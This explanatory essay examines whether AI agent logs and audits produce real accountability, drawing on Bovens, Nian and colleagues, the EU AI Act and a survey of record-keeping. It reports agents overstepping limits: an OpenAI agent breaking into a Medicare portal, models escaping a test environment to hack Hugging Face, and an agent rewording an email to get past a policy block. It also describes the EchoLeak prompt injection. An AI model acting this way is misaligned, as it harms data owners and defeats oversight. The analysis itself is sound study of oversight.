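# Logs, Audits and Accountability for AI Systems: Whether Recording More Is Enough, and Who Checks the Records

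## What logs, audits and accountability are

Companies that build or run AI systems keep records of what those systems do, and lawmakers increasingly require them to. If a system causes harm, the records are meant to help somebody work out what happened and hold a person or an organisation to account. Much of the current interest is in AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. The vocabulary comes from bookkeeping, law and public administration, and people use it loosely, often writing "transparent" where they mean "accountable".

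An example helps distinguish logs, audits and accountability. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) imagine a company whose agent looks through customer records, queries an outside service, then writes and sends an email for a human operator. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed information that should have stayed private. Someone now wants to know what happened, whether the agent broke a rule, and who is accountable. Nian and colleagues think that, with most agents now in use, nobody could answer these questions with confidence.

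### What the agent did

A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system or its operator writes as they happen. The log of a single agent's run is called a transcript. It holds the agent's actions, their results and often the reasoning the agent wrote out along the way. Transcripts accumulate quickly. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October 2026 that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" in search of break-ins at Australian government websites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a fairly demanding list of what a log should contain: inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and reasoning traces that include even the plans the agent rejected.

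Suppose the company's transcript has only two entries, one for the query to the customer records and one for the email. Nian and colleagues add earlier events that such a transcript would omit. The agent had first tried to send a different email. A policy check blocked it, the agent changed the content and tried again, and a human approved the second attempt. An investigator with only the two entries cannot tell whether this was an ordinary run or one in which the agent got around a block, and cannot see that a person approved the message. The transcript lacks completeness, which means that a log contains every event it should. The investigator may well not notice the gap, because the log looks the same whether an event never happened or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that markers for the start and end of each phase of a run might help, but they consider this an open problem.

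A log entry can also be nearly useless. If it shows that the agent called a database but omits the query and the data returned, an investigator cannot tell whose records the agent saw.

### How the agent came to be there

Even a perfect transcript records nothing from before the run. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *from* a system, which describe how it actually functioned, and records *about* it, which describe how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. Logs are records from a system, while records about a system include risk assessments, test data, model specifications and staff training manuals. In the email case, the transcript would show the agent sending the message. Records about the agent, if the company wrote any, might include a memo approving its access to customer data or the results of a test for leaks.

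Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, emphasise these organisational records. They write about automated decisions on matters like credit and welfare, and argue that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose people use it for or in an assumption someone made while designing it. The people responsible often don't think to record these things, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". They also warn that incomplete records can mislead people about where the problem lies. In the email example, the agent looks careless to someone who has only the transcript, but the real mistake may have been giving it the whole customer database.

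Records about a system probably also take more effort than the logs it produces, because software can log automatically as it runs, while someone has to write down the reasons for a design choice. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Software recorded information automatically in 87% of their organisations, and 47% kept some records manually. Respondents who described these manual records most often mentioned system design and updates.

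### Whether it broke a rule

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against a stated standard, ending in a finding. The standard has to be definite enough to test. "Do not disclose too much" is too vague, but "no email with customer data goes out without a manager's approval" can be tested. Nian and colleagues work with mechanical rules like the second, and point out that an auditor who checks one against a log can reach three results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log is not sufficient to decide.

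They prove that a rule is undecidable from a log if any field the rule requires is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule. The approval rule, for example, might require the content of the email, the time of sending and the approval. They acknowledge that "this is not a deep result", but it means that logging more entries doesn't help if they all lack a required field. If a company logs ten million emails in a format with no field for approvals, no auditor can tell from that log whether the agent followed the approval rule.

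Audits of AI systems involve much more than reading logs. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, lists methods that include comparing a model's inputs with its outputs, reviewing code, and something close to journalism, in which the auditor maps who knew what and when. The auditor may be inside or outside the company. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, make independence part of the definition of an audit, and Diakopoulos suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" might be a better word when a product team examines its own product. That distinction has some merit, but the broader sense of "audit" leaves room to ask how independent the auditor was in each case.

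Transparency, the availability of information about a system to people outside it, is a separate concept. The company could publish a detailed description of its email agent without telling the recipient anything about the email. It could also let one inspector read every transcript while keeping them all from the public. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability, a system's capacity to be independently assessed, from transparency, though they think transparency helps.

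### Who answers for it

Nian and colleagues define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. That is a sensible target for an engineer. But an auditor could do both and file a report without anyone having to answer to anyone else for the violations, and the people whose data leaked would be no better off.

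Political scientists have a fuller notion of accountability, and its standard source is Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, was writing about the institutions of the European Union, where he found the word so popular that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrow definition, which Cobbe et al. and Chappidi et al., among others, have since applied to algorithms. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is whatever body or public the actor must answer to, such as a regulator, a court or a customer. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum may question and judge the actor, and the actor may suffer consequences or, occasionally, receive a reward.

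Accountability therefore has four steps: information, questioning, judgement and consequence. In the email case, the company would have to inform a body such as a data protection regulator of what the agent did, and give its reasons. The regulator could question whether the account is adequate, by asking where the entry for the blocked email is, and whether the conduct was legitimate, by asking why an agent was reading these records. Once the regulator reached a judgement, the company could face a fine, an order to change the system, or just bad publicity.

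A log contributes only part of the information step. The regulator can learn from it that the agent sent the email and what the email said. The log cannot justify the company's decision to let an agent write to customers, because a justification has to come from a person and be open to rejection by someone else. The later steps also need a forum that is entitled to ask questions and has some power over the actor, and improving the log will not create one. Transparency is insufficient for a similar reason. Bovens regards open information as a prerequisite for accountability, but publishing information does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by any specific forum.

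Scholars disagree about the last step. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens argues that without the *possibility* of sanctions, an actor is merely providing information, with no commitment on its part. He does not require that anyone actually impose a sanction. He prefers the softer word "consequences" because an ombudsman, for example, often has no formal power to punish but can still be very effective at getting people redress.

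AI makes it harder to say who the actor is. Bovens allows the actor to be an individual or an organisation. An agent can generate an explanation on request, but it is hard to see what a fine or a ruined career would mean for it, so in practice the actor is the company or somebody in it. Bovens calls the difficulty of identifying that person the problem of many hands. The email, for example, passed through an operator, an agent, an outside service and a human approver. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its head, every member alike, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens finds individual accountability the most adequate morally, but it probably also requires the most detailed records, because the forum has to establish exactly who did what. A regulator that fines the company can skip most of that. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)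 recommends a middle course, with detailed logs that tie each action to an individual agent. It also recommends attaching accountability to roles allocated in advance, such as a system owner or an approval authority, so that not everything depends on finding one decisive actor afterwards. How much a log needs to contain therefore depends partly on whom the forum means to hold to account.

Bovens counts at least five kinds of forum (political, legal, administrative, professional and social), each with its own demands for information. The recipient of the email fits awkwardly into these categories. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party beside the actor and the forum, with courts often arbitrating disputes over harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) goes further, arguing that being harmed through blameworthy action is almost always enough to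 make someone a member of the forum, who can then demand explanations. Theorists also differ on when an account is due. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) reads Bovens as requiring the actor to update the forum regularly, whereas Lindberg lets the person who delegated the power demand an account at any time. Under Lindberg's version, a company would have to keep its logs long enough to answer a later demand.

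### The steps in a real case

An incident in Australia shows how much time can pass between recording an event, finding it in the records and reporting it. On 19 June 2026 an internal agent at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was researching medical spending when it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, where staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. OpenAI had custody of the records, meaning that it held them and decided who could see them, and it knew of the breach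 for about four weeks before it notified the Australian government.

On 6 October, a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Asked about the delay, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's own email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", which is a judgement in Bovens's sense.

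Consequences are harder to find. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that it had not begun an investigation because it had received no formal report of a crime, according to a press account in HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* (2026). Bovens would probably count the public apology and the headlines as informal consequences, but formal ones await legislation. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory reporting and a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, both part of a bill he plans to introduce in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that, for the time being, it was up to them whether to notify anyone, so the obligation that Bovens puts at the start of the relation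 was absent.

A court is a more powerful forum than a parliamentary committee because a judge can compel a company to produce records that a committee might only hear described. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a separate incident in July, in which the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to The New Republic's *California Sues AI Giant Over Rogue Bot Activity*.

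### The two questions in dispute

One question is whether more records bring more accountability. Nian and colleagues claim that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This is hard to fault as a claim about what is necessary, because a regulator that cannot find out what the agent did has little to judge. Critics doubt that having records means somebody will answer for what is in them. Diakopoulos makes the same point about audits, writing that forums must still work to understand, use and apply the results.

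The other question is who checks the records and their checkers. Someone could have altered the email agent's transcript before the investigator opened it, or the entries could have been false from the start. The company can hire an auditor to check the transcript, but the auditor may be careless or may depend on the company for fees. Anyone who audits the auditor could have the same problems.

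## The case for recording more

People usually investigate an AI agent after it has acted, for example after it has sent an email, and those involved remember only the parts they saw. Without a record, nobody can reconstruct what the agent did, so nobody can judge it or work out who was responsible. Nian and colleagues therefore argue that accountability needs auditability, meaning that a system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to reach a verdict.

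Supporters of logging can point to flight recorders when critics object that hardly anyone will ever read most of the records. An airliner's cockpit voice recorder tapes over its own older audio, and on nearly every flight nobody listens to any of it. It is still worth carrying because nobody can make the recording after a crash. If AI logs are similar, the share of them that anyone reads is a poor measure of whether they are worth keeping.

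*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) takes as one of its models aviation, where investigators use detailed reports of accidents and near misses to trace causes from the unsafe act back to the surrounding conditions, the supervision and the organisation. Ezell and colleagues want to do the same for AI agents, but existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely include the logs.

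Developers also have to keep records until someone needs them. OpenAI's security team found the Medicare breach by searching old runs, up to eight weeks after it happened. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, the team might well have found nothing. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to store customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies. They think a short default is reasonable if developers can extend it for an investigation, and they suggest keeping logs longer when incidents are more likely or would be more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases. Some customers had agreements under which the developer stored nothing, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible.

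The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because a data leak, unlike a crash, can go unnoticed, and then nobody opens the log. Aviation regulators also prescribe which measurements a flight recorder must take, so investigators know in advance what data they will have. AI agents have no equivalent list that everyone accepts, and much of the work on logging is an attempt to write one.

### Five conditions for a verdict

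Nian and colleagues ask what evidence an auditor would need to defend a verdict. In a full verdict, the auditor identifies the action, its context, whether it broke a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. Each of these depends on a separate condition.

They call the first condition action recoverability and measure it by both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary details that the log preserves for each one. A log of bare tool calls can score 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

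Lifecycle coverage measures which phases of a run are logged, including retries, approvals and hand-offs between agents. A single percentage is again not enough, because a log that covers 90% of the phases might be missing one step or a thousand, depending on how long the missing phases were.

Policy checkability means an auditor can tell from the log whether the agent followed a given rule. Responsibility attribution means the auditor can trace an action from whatever carried it out back to whoever started it. Suppose agent A gives a task to agent B, and B uses a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. If the log records only B's call, B looks responsible for a task that A began.

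The last condition is evidence integrity, for which Nian and colleagues define four levels:

- Level 0: the log has no protection, and someone could change an entry without detection.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- Level 2: hashes, which are short codes computed from the entries, link them together, so a later change breaks the links.
- Level 3: digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the original system.

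The other four conditions depend on this one, since an auditor who cannot trust the log cannot trust anything inferred from it. A company also can't repair a weak log afterwards. Signing an old log can reveal changes made after the signature, but not changes made before it.

Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor needs all five conditions, because each can fail while the others appear to hold. They don't formally prove that the five are sufficient, or say how high a system should score on each. Their framework is probably more useful as a list of ways a log can fail than as a test for a system to pass.

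### Ten events or ten million

Policy checkability is the subject of their Proposition 1, the result that a rule is undecidable if a field it requires is missing throughout the log. The proof is short. Take the rule that an agent needs human approval each time it uses the email tool. To apply it, an auditor needs the name of the tool, the time of use and the approval. Call this set of required fields F. Now take every event that could bear on the rule, and let R₁ be the set of fields that the log preserves about the first event, R₂ the set for the second, and so on up to Rₙ. The auditor can decide the rule only if the preserved fields, taken together, include all the required ones:

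F ⊆ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

If the log's format has no field for approval, then approval is in none of the sets on the right, so it is not in their union. The condition fails and the rule is undecidable, however large n is. Ten million entries that each hold a tool name, a time and the text of an email provide the same three kinds of information as ten entries in that format.

Adding the field is necessary but may not be enough. If one email in a thousand has a recorded approval, the union contains an approval field, but the auditor still can't tell whether the other 999 were approved. The proposition is also a little too strict for compound rules. Suppose every email needs approval and must be sent during office hours. Under the proposition, this rule is undecidable if the log has no approval field, but a log that shows an email sent at midnight still proves a violation. An auditor can avoid this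 problem by checking the two requirements as separate rules.

More seriously, the framework covers only rules that a machine can check. Nian and colleagues leave other rules as an open problem, such as one against disclosing information that could identify a customer. It is hard to say which fields would show whether that rule had been broken, since a job title and a postcode might identify one customer but not another.

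The best argument for logging is about what to record, much more than how much. "Log everything" is poor advice unless someone has first worked out which questions the log will be used to answer, and by then the log they need may be fairly small. Anthropic's "hundreds of millions of transcripts" could be excellent or poor evidence, depending on which fields they contain.

### Whether it is practical

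Nian and colleagues support their position with three sets of results, all from tools they developed. The first set concerns how far current agents are from being auditable. Their program Agent Audit scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of which it rated critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

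These are security problems, and the scan did not measure whether the projects kept adequate logs. Nian and colleagues argue that a system which fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence, which is plausible but indirect. The 617 findings are also better read as a list of things to inspect than as a count of defects, since only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings and then automatically classified 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate choice to trust its plugins, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects.

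The second set of results, on how much recording slows a system down, is stronger. Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, checks each tool call against a set of rules before the call runs. It then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a human, and writes a signed record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and for 99% of calls the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A user would not notice this, because a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

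The same check can both prevent harm and record it, which answers the objection that companies should concentrate on prevention and worry less about recording. Nian and colleagues add that someone may still need to explain a blocked action or trace an allowed one. But the 8.3 milliseconds covers only the delay, not the cost of storing the records and protecting the personal data in them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with the data protection principle of collecting as little as possible, but they don't resolve the conflict.

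The third set of results concerns what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The method tested hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, which lets an auditor with the key infer which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text units correctly. In a separate test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, though the alternatives reached at most 4.2%. The method cannot check rules or repair altered records. It is also another way of recording in advance, because someone has to set up the signal before the agents run.

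Nobody has yet shown the whole process working. Nian and colleagues say they have not measured all five conditions for any one deployed system and produced a verdict.

### What investigators ask for

Investigators often want to know *why* something happened, which takes more evidence than checking whether a rule was followed. Ezell and colleagues group the possible causes into three kinds. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are observable failures in how the agent handled these, such as overlooking an instruction. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that agents think like people.

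In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which ordinary users don't see. An investigator who had only the users' messages and the replies would have missed that change and might have blamed the model's training.

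Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers and deployers to keep three kinds of information. Activity logs should record the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first, along with the system prompt, reasoning traces, times and version numbers. System documentation should include a log of changes to each version, and investigators may also need access to the system itself to rerun the incident. Information about tools should cover what each tool allowed the agent to do, what errors it returned, and its state before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart. An incident report can omit or redact sensitive parts, as long as the developer keeps the full version for investigators.

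Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from genuine requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures would need different fixes. Reasoning traces might show which one occurred, although a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions.

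Some AI failures result from decisions people made months earlier. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that its own underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. The bank needs to know which version of the chatbot was running, with what settings, who approved its release, and whether anyone made emergency changes. In many organisations, this information is scattered across software tools, configuration files and emails.

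The proposed remedy is to record human decisions as events in the same log as the technical ones. Each approval or waiver (a decision to set aside a normal control) gets its own entry, which records the person responsible, the reason, what the decision covers and any conditions. This brings some of the records that people usually write by hand about a system into the system's own log. An industry could also require an approval entry before every deployment entry. That would show who approved a system's release, but not whether anyone approved a particular email, so the rule in the example for Proposition 1 would still be undecidable.

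Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source program to show that this is feasible, but they did not test whether it helps anyone investigate a real incident. They say such a log shows the order of events but not whether one caused another, so the bank would still have to interview its staff. Nian and colleagues object that the scheme covers a model's training and release but has no event types for an agent's tool calls, retries or hand-offs. The two approaches complement each other fairly well, because investigating the email case might require a record of the agent's second attempt or of the manager giving it the database.

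### Who should record what

The 2026 Singapore Consensus divides the work of logging among several parties. It came out of a meeting that May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) makes auditability one of ten principles. It asks agent developers to build the logging and an interface through which users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. The organisations that deploy the agent should adapt the logging to their own setting, protect the logs against tampering, and set up alerts so that the data is useful during an incident. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them should keep the records consistent.

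These recommendations are not binding, but Bengio and colleagues see regulators converging on a baseline in which logs are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. That seems somewhat optimistic about the European Union, whose AI Act is one of their main examples. Article 12 of the Act requires automatic logging but does not mention tampering.

The Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the main areas, including recruitment, credit, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, along with AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The duties probably would not apply to an office agent that answers customers' emails.

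Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and overseeing its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for the logs it controls. In the Act as adopted in 2024, both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would have covered the gap in the Medicare case, but might not cover a mortgage complaint made a year later.

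Article 12 is much less specific about fields. It sets a minimum list for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The last is the kind of approval field that Nian and colleagues have in mind. For recruitment systems, the article states only the purposes of logging, so a provider might comply with a log that doesn't record whether a person reviewed a rejected application. The technical standards that may fill this gap are late.

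The duties do not apply yet, partly because the standards are late. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment and credit. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay covers deployers as well as providers. According to Legal 500, the new dates are fixed, so companies should not expect another extension if the standards are still missing. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers those intended for public authorities. A private employer could therefore keep using a recruitment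 system from before December 2027, and the Act might never require anyone to log what it does.

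## The case that more records do not bring accountability

Even if the AI Act's logging duties covered every AI system, logs would supply only part of the information that accountability requires. Critics think supporters of logging assume that questioning, judgement and consequences will follow, and some believe that keeping more records can make these steps harder.

### Seeing a system without power over it

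*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency as a way to govern algorithms. Ananny and Crawford object to the assumption that anyone who can see a system knows how it works and can control it. They were writing about transparency in general, but several of the limits apply to logs.

The most important objection is that people can have information without the power to act on it. A person whose data leaked could read the whole transcript and still have no way to make the company answer a question about it. Embarrassment might lead the company to change, but *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, warns that organisations often keep their bad practices unless the public or the government puts pressure on them. In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue that algorithmic accountability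 requires a critical audience. Such an audience resembles Bovens's forum, but it can be critical without having power over anyone.

People can also see a record without understanding it. A layperson may read in a transcript that an agent sent an email and still not know whether this was normal or why it happened. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), which examines the algorithm that Canada uses to triage visa applications, argues from earlier research that disclosures tend to suit auditors, regulators and technical experts. People affected by the decisions get much less from them, so they compare experiences and build their own theories of how the system works. This is a strong objection to publishing logs and calling the result accountability, but a weaker one to keeping logs for a regulator, who can hire people to read them.

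Companies can also hide information by disclosing too much at once. If a regulator asks what the email agent did in March, the company could hand over ten million entries with no index and truthfully say that it had withheld nothing. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) raises a related worry that disclosure can shift the burden onto users. Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to inspect what an agent did on their behalf. That seems useful, but a company could later argue that a user who had the log and missed a mistake was partly to blame.

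Ananny and Crawford also point out that systems change over time. Someone who uses last month's log to learn how the agent handles customer data may be learning about a version that no longer exists. Version numbers in the log would at least reveal the change.

Logs can be necessary for accountability without being sufficient, so none of this is an argument for keeping fewer of them. Disclosure can even substitute for a forum that has failed. *SoK* (2023), a survey of technologies that use logs to provide transparency, reports the view that there is little evidence that transparency is an effective accountability mechanism, but adds that in countries without effective regulation it can help people get around corrupt official audits. Ananny and Crawford want a form of accountability that works with the limits of transparency. They identify ways openness can fail, but their argument is conceptual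 and doesn't establish how often it does.

### Too much to read

The problem of reading the logs is easier to quantify. Suppose a company's agents perform 1,000,000 logged actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer, either a person or a program, checks every action, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

Suppose 10 of a million actions are harmful, and a reviewer flags 9 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless ones. The 9 true flags are then mixed in with about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct. Harmful actions are so rare that even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false flags than true ones.

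Now suppose the company decides to be more thorough and logs ten times as many actions. The effect depends on what the extra actions are:

| Actions logged per day | Harmful actions | True flags | False flags | Total flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | about 10,000 | about 1,100 |
| 10,000,000, with only harmless actions added | 10 | 9 | about 100,000 | about 11,000 |
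| 10,000,000, with harmful actions added in proportion | 100 | 90 | about 100,000 | about 1,100 |

In the second row, the company has ten times as many false flags but has caught nothing new. If each flag takes one person a minute to examine, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour days for the first row and about 208 for the second.

Most companies would not hire 208 people to do this. If the company employs one person, who examines 480 flags a day in random order, that person finds about three harmful actions a week in the smaller log but only about one every three weeks in the larger log. The extra records of harmless actions make the company worse at finding harm, even though the log is accurate and complete.

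The third row shows when this argument fails. If the company had been failing to log harmful actions as often as harmless ones, logging everything leaves the ratio unchanged and makes it possible to find ten times as many harmful actions. So the argument only counts against recording actions that are unlikely to matter, and a company may not know in advance which ones those are.

More readable logs would help too, but they would have to reduce false flags greatly. For half of the flags to be correct, the reviewer could wrongly flag only about 9 in a million harmless actions, less than a thousandth of the 1% rate. A second check can remove most of the false flags. If it has the same error rates and examines only what the first check flagged, about 8 true flags and roughly 100 false ones remain, and one person can examine them in under two hours. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated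 mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same harmless pattern, the second check removes far fewer false flags.

Recording more detail about each action, unlike recording more actions, can reduce how much a reviewer has to read. For example, if the log shows which emails a manager approved, the reviewer can skip them, provided the approvals are reliable. But extra detail can also make errors harder for people to spot. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) cites research in which information overload made people worse at noticing a system's errors.

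A better reply from supporters of logging is that nobody needs to read a whole log. When a customer complains about an email, an investigator can search for the customer's address and the date, and another nine million entries about other people add almost no work. Flight recorders work this way, since investigators know after a crash which recording to open. The length of a log is mainly a problem for anyone looking for harm that nobody has reported.

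Searching helps with some of that too, as it did in the Medicare case. An investigator who knows that agents sometimes break into government websites can search for every visit to one. Searching for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of is much harder, so a person or an AI system has to read entries without knowing what to look for.

### Producing what can be audited

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that checking an organisation changes it. He studied how auditing spread in Britain from the 1980s into areas such as hospitals and universities. Auditors cannot watch all of an organisation's work, so they examine its internal controls and the paperwork those controls generate. The organisation learns to produce good paperwork. Sometimes this has little effect on the real work, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures everyone. At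 other times people change the work to make it easier to audit, and the work can get worse as a result.

Suppose an auditor checks whether a manager approved every email that contained customer data. The company adds an approval button, and the manager clicks it 400 times a day without reading the emails. The log now has an approval for every email, so the agent passes the audit, but the customers are no safer. Under Nian and colleagues' framework, the rule would be checkable and the agent compliant. A better log could expose the problem, because 400 approvals in ten minutes would be hard to defend, but the manager could then space out the clicks and still not read the emails.

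Harms that are hard to audit may also get less attention. Diakopoulos notes that some effects of AI become visible only over a long period, which makes them hard to audit. If regulators judge a company mainly by its audits, the company has less reason to worry about those effects. Transparency scores have a similar weakness, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) lists gaming the index among its limitations.

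Some of the closest evidence from AI comes from Chappidi and colleagues, who use the term "accountability capture" for the way organisations rearrange their work, and people change their behaviour, to meet record-keeping requirements. They adapted the idea from Philip Agre, who in 1993 described how companies reorganise activities so that computers can track them. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of software that monitors office attendance through employees' entry badges. Employees can learn from records about the software which thresholds trigger a warning. Some then tap in, stay briefly and leave, a practice known as "coffee badging". Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours, which requires more tracking.

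In a survey of 100 practitioners, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. One respondent said that colleagues had become more serious about documenting what was relevant. Supporters of record-keeping hope for changes like these, and critics should acknowledge them.

But 23 of the 100 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. The most striking report describes people who made "mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements", meaning their performance targets, and then reversed the changes after the audit. The auditor would have seen tidy records that were false only on the day of the audit. This is a literal example of Power's argument, though it comes from a single respondent.

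The survey also suggests that organisations often keep records for internal purposes. In 47% of responses, the organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, compared with 31% that kept them for legal or regulatory compliance. Only 11% had received queries or challenges about their records from outside organisations. In Bovens's terms, the forum is often the employer and the actor is the employee. Some respondents described colleagues as less active or depressed, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". A law that requires more logging to hold companies to account could therefore give managers more information about their staff while outsiders seldom ask for any. The surveillance also extends to users, about whom 41% of organisations recorded information.

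These percentages should be read cautiously. Chappidi and colleagues recruited working professionals with software experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They screened 400 people for experience with algorithmic systems and stopped when they had 100 full responses, from 21 countries. Most respondents had five years of experience or less, so few were likely to have seen how their organisation handled a serious investigation. The sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would give the 23% figure a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Respondents were also describing their colleagues' behaviour, and they may not have noticed records that were falsified well.

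The survey can show that evasion and staff surveillance occur in a range of organisations, but not how common they are across the industry. It also cannot show whether keeping more records makes organisations less accountable, because that would require a comparison with organisations that keep fewer.

### Disclosure and trust

Disclosing more may also fail to make people trust an organisation. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill observed that institutions were publishing more about themselves than ever, without any obvious gain in public trust. In her view, deception damages trust much more than secrecy does, and demands for openness can encourage deception. People who expect outsiders to read everything they write have a reason to be less candid.

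Ojewale and colleagues propose logging the reason for each approval and waiver. But an engineer who knows that a court might read the entry may write "risk assessed as low" when the real reason was that the release was already late. The entry would be in the right field and signed by the right person, but it would mislead an investigator. Without the requirement, the engineer might have told a colleague the truth in an email.

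Experts often rely on judgement that outsiders cannot follow. Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that demanding reasons the public can understand may therefore push even honest experts towards decisions that are easy to explain. For example, a safety researcher with a well-founded suspicion about an agent might delay its release only if it fails a standard test, because a failed test is easier to explain than a suspicion. Nguyen accepts that leaving experts unchecked is also dangerous, because they may lie, cheat or act on their biases.

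I think these arguments apply much more to the reasons people write down than to automatic logs. A program that records each tool call has no reputation to protect, and it records the same call whether or not anyone will publish it. The arguments are also mainly against disclosure to the general public. O'Neill wanted what she called intelligent accountability, where people with enough time and experience examine the evidence and report on it. Such people would presumably want good logs.

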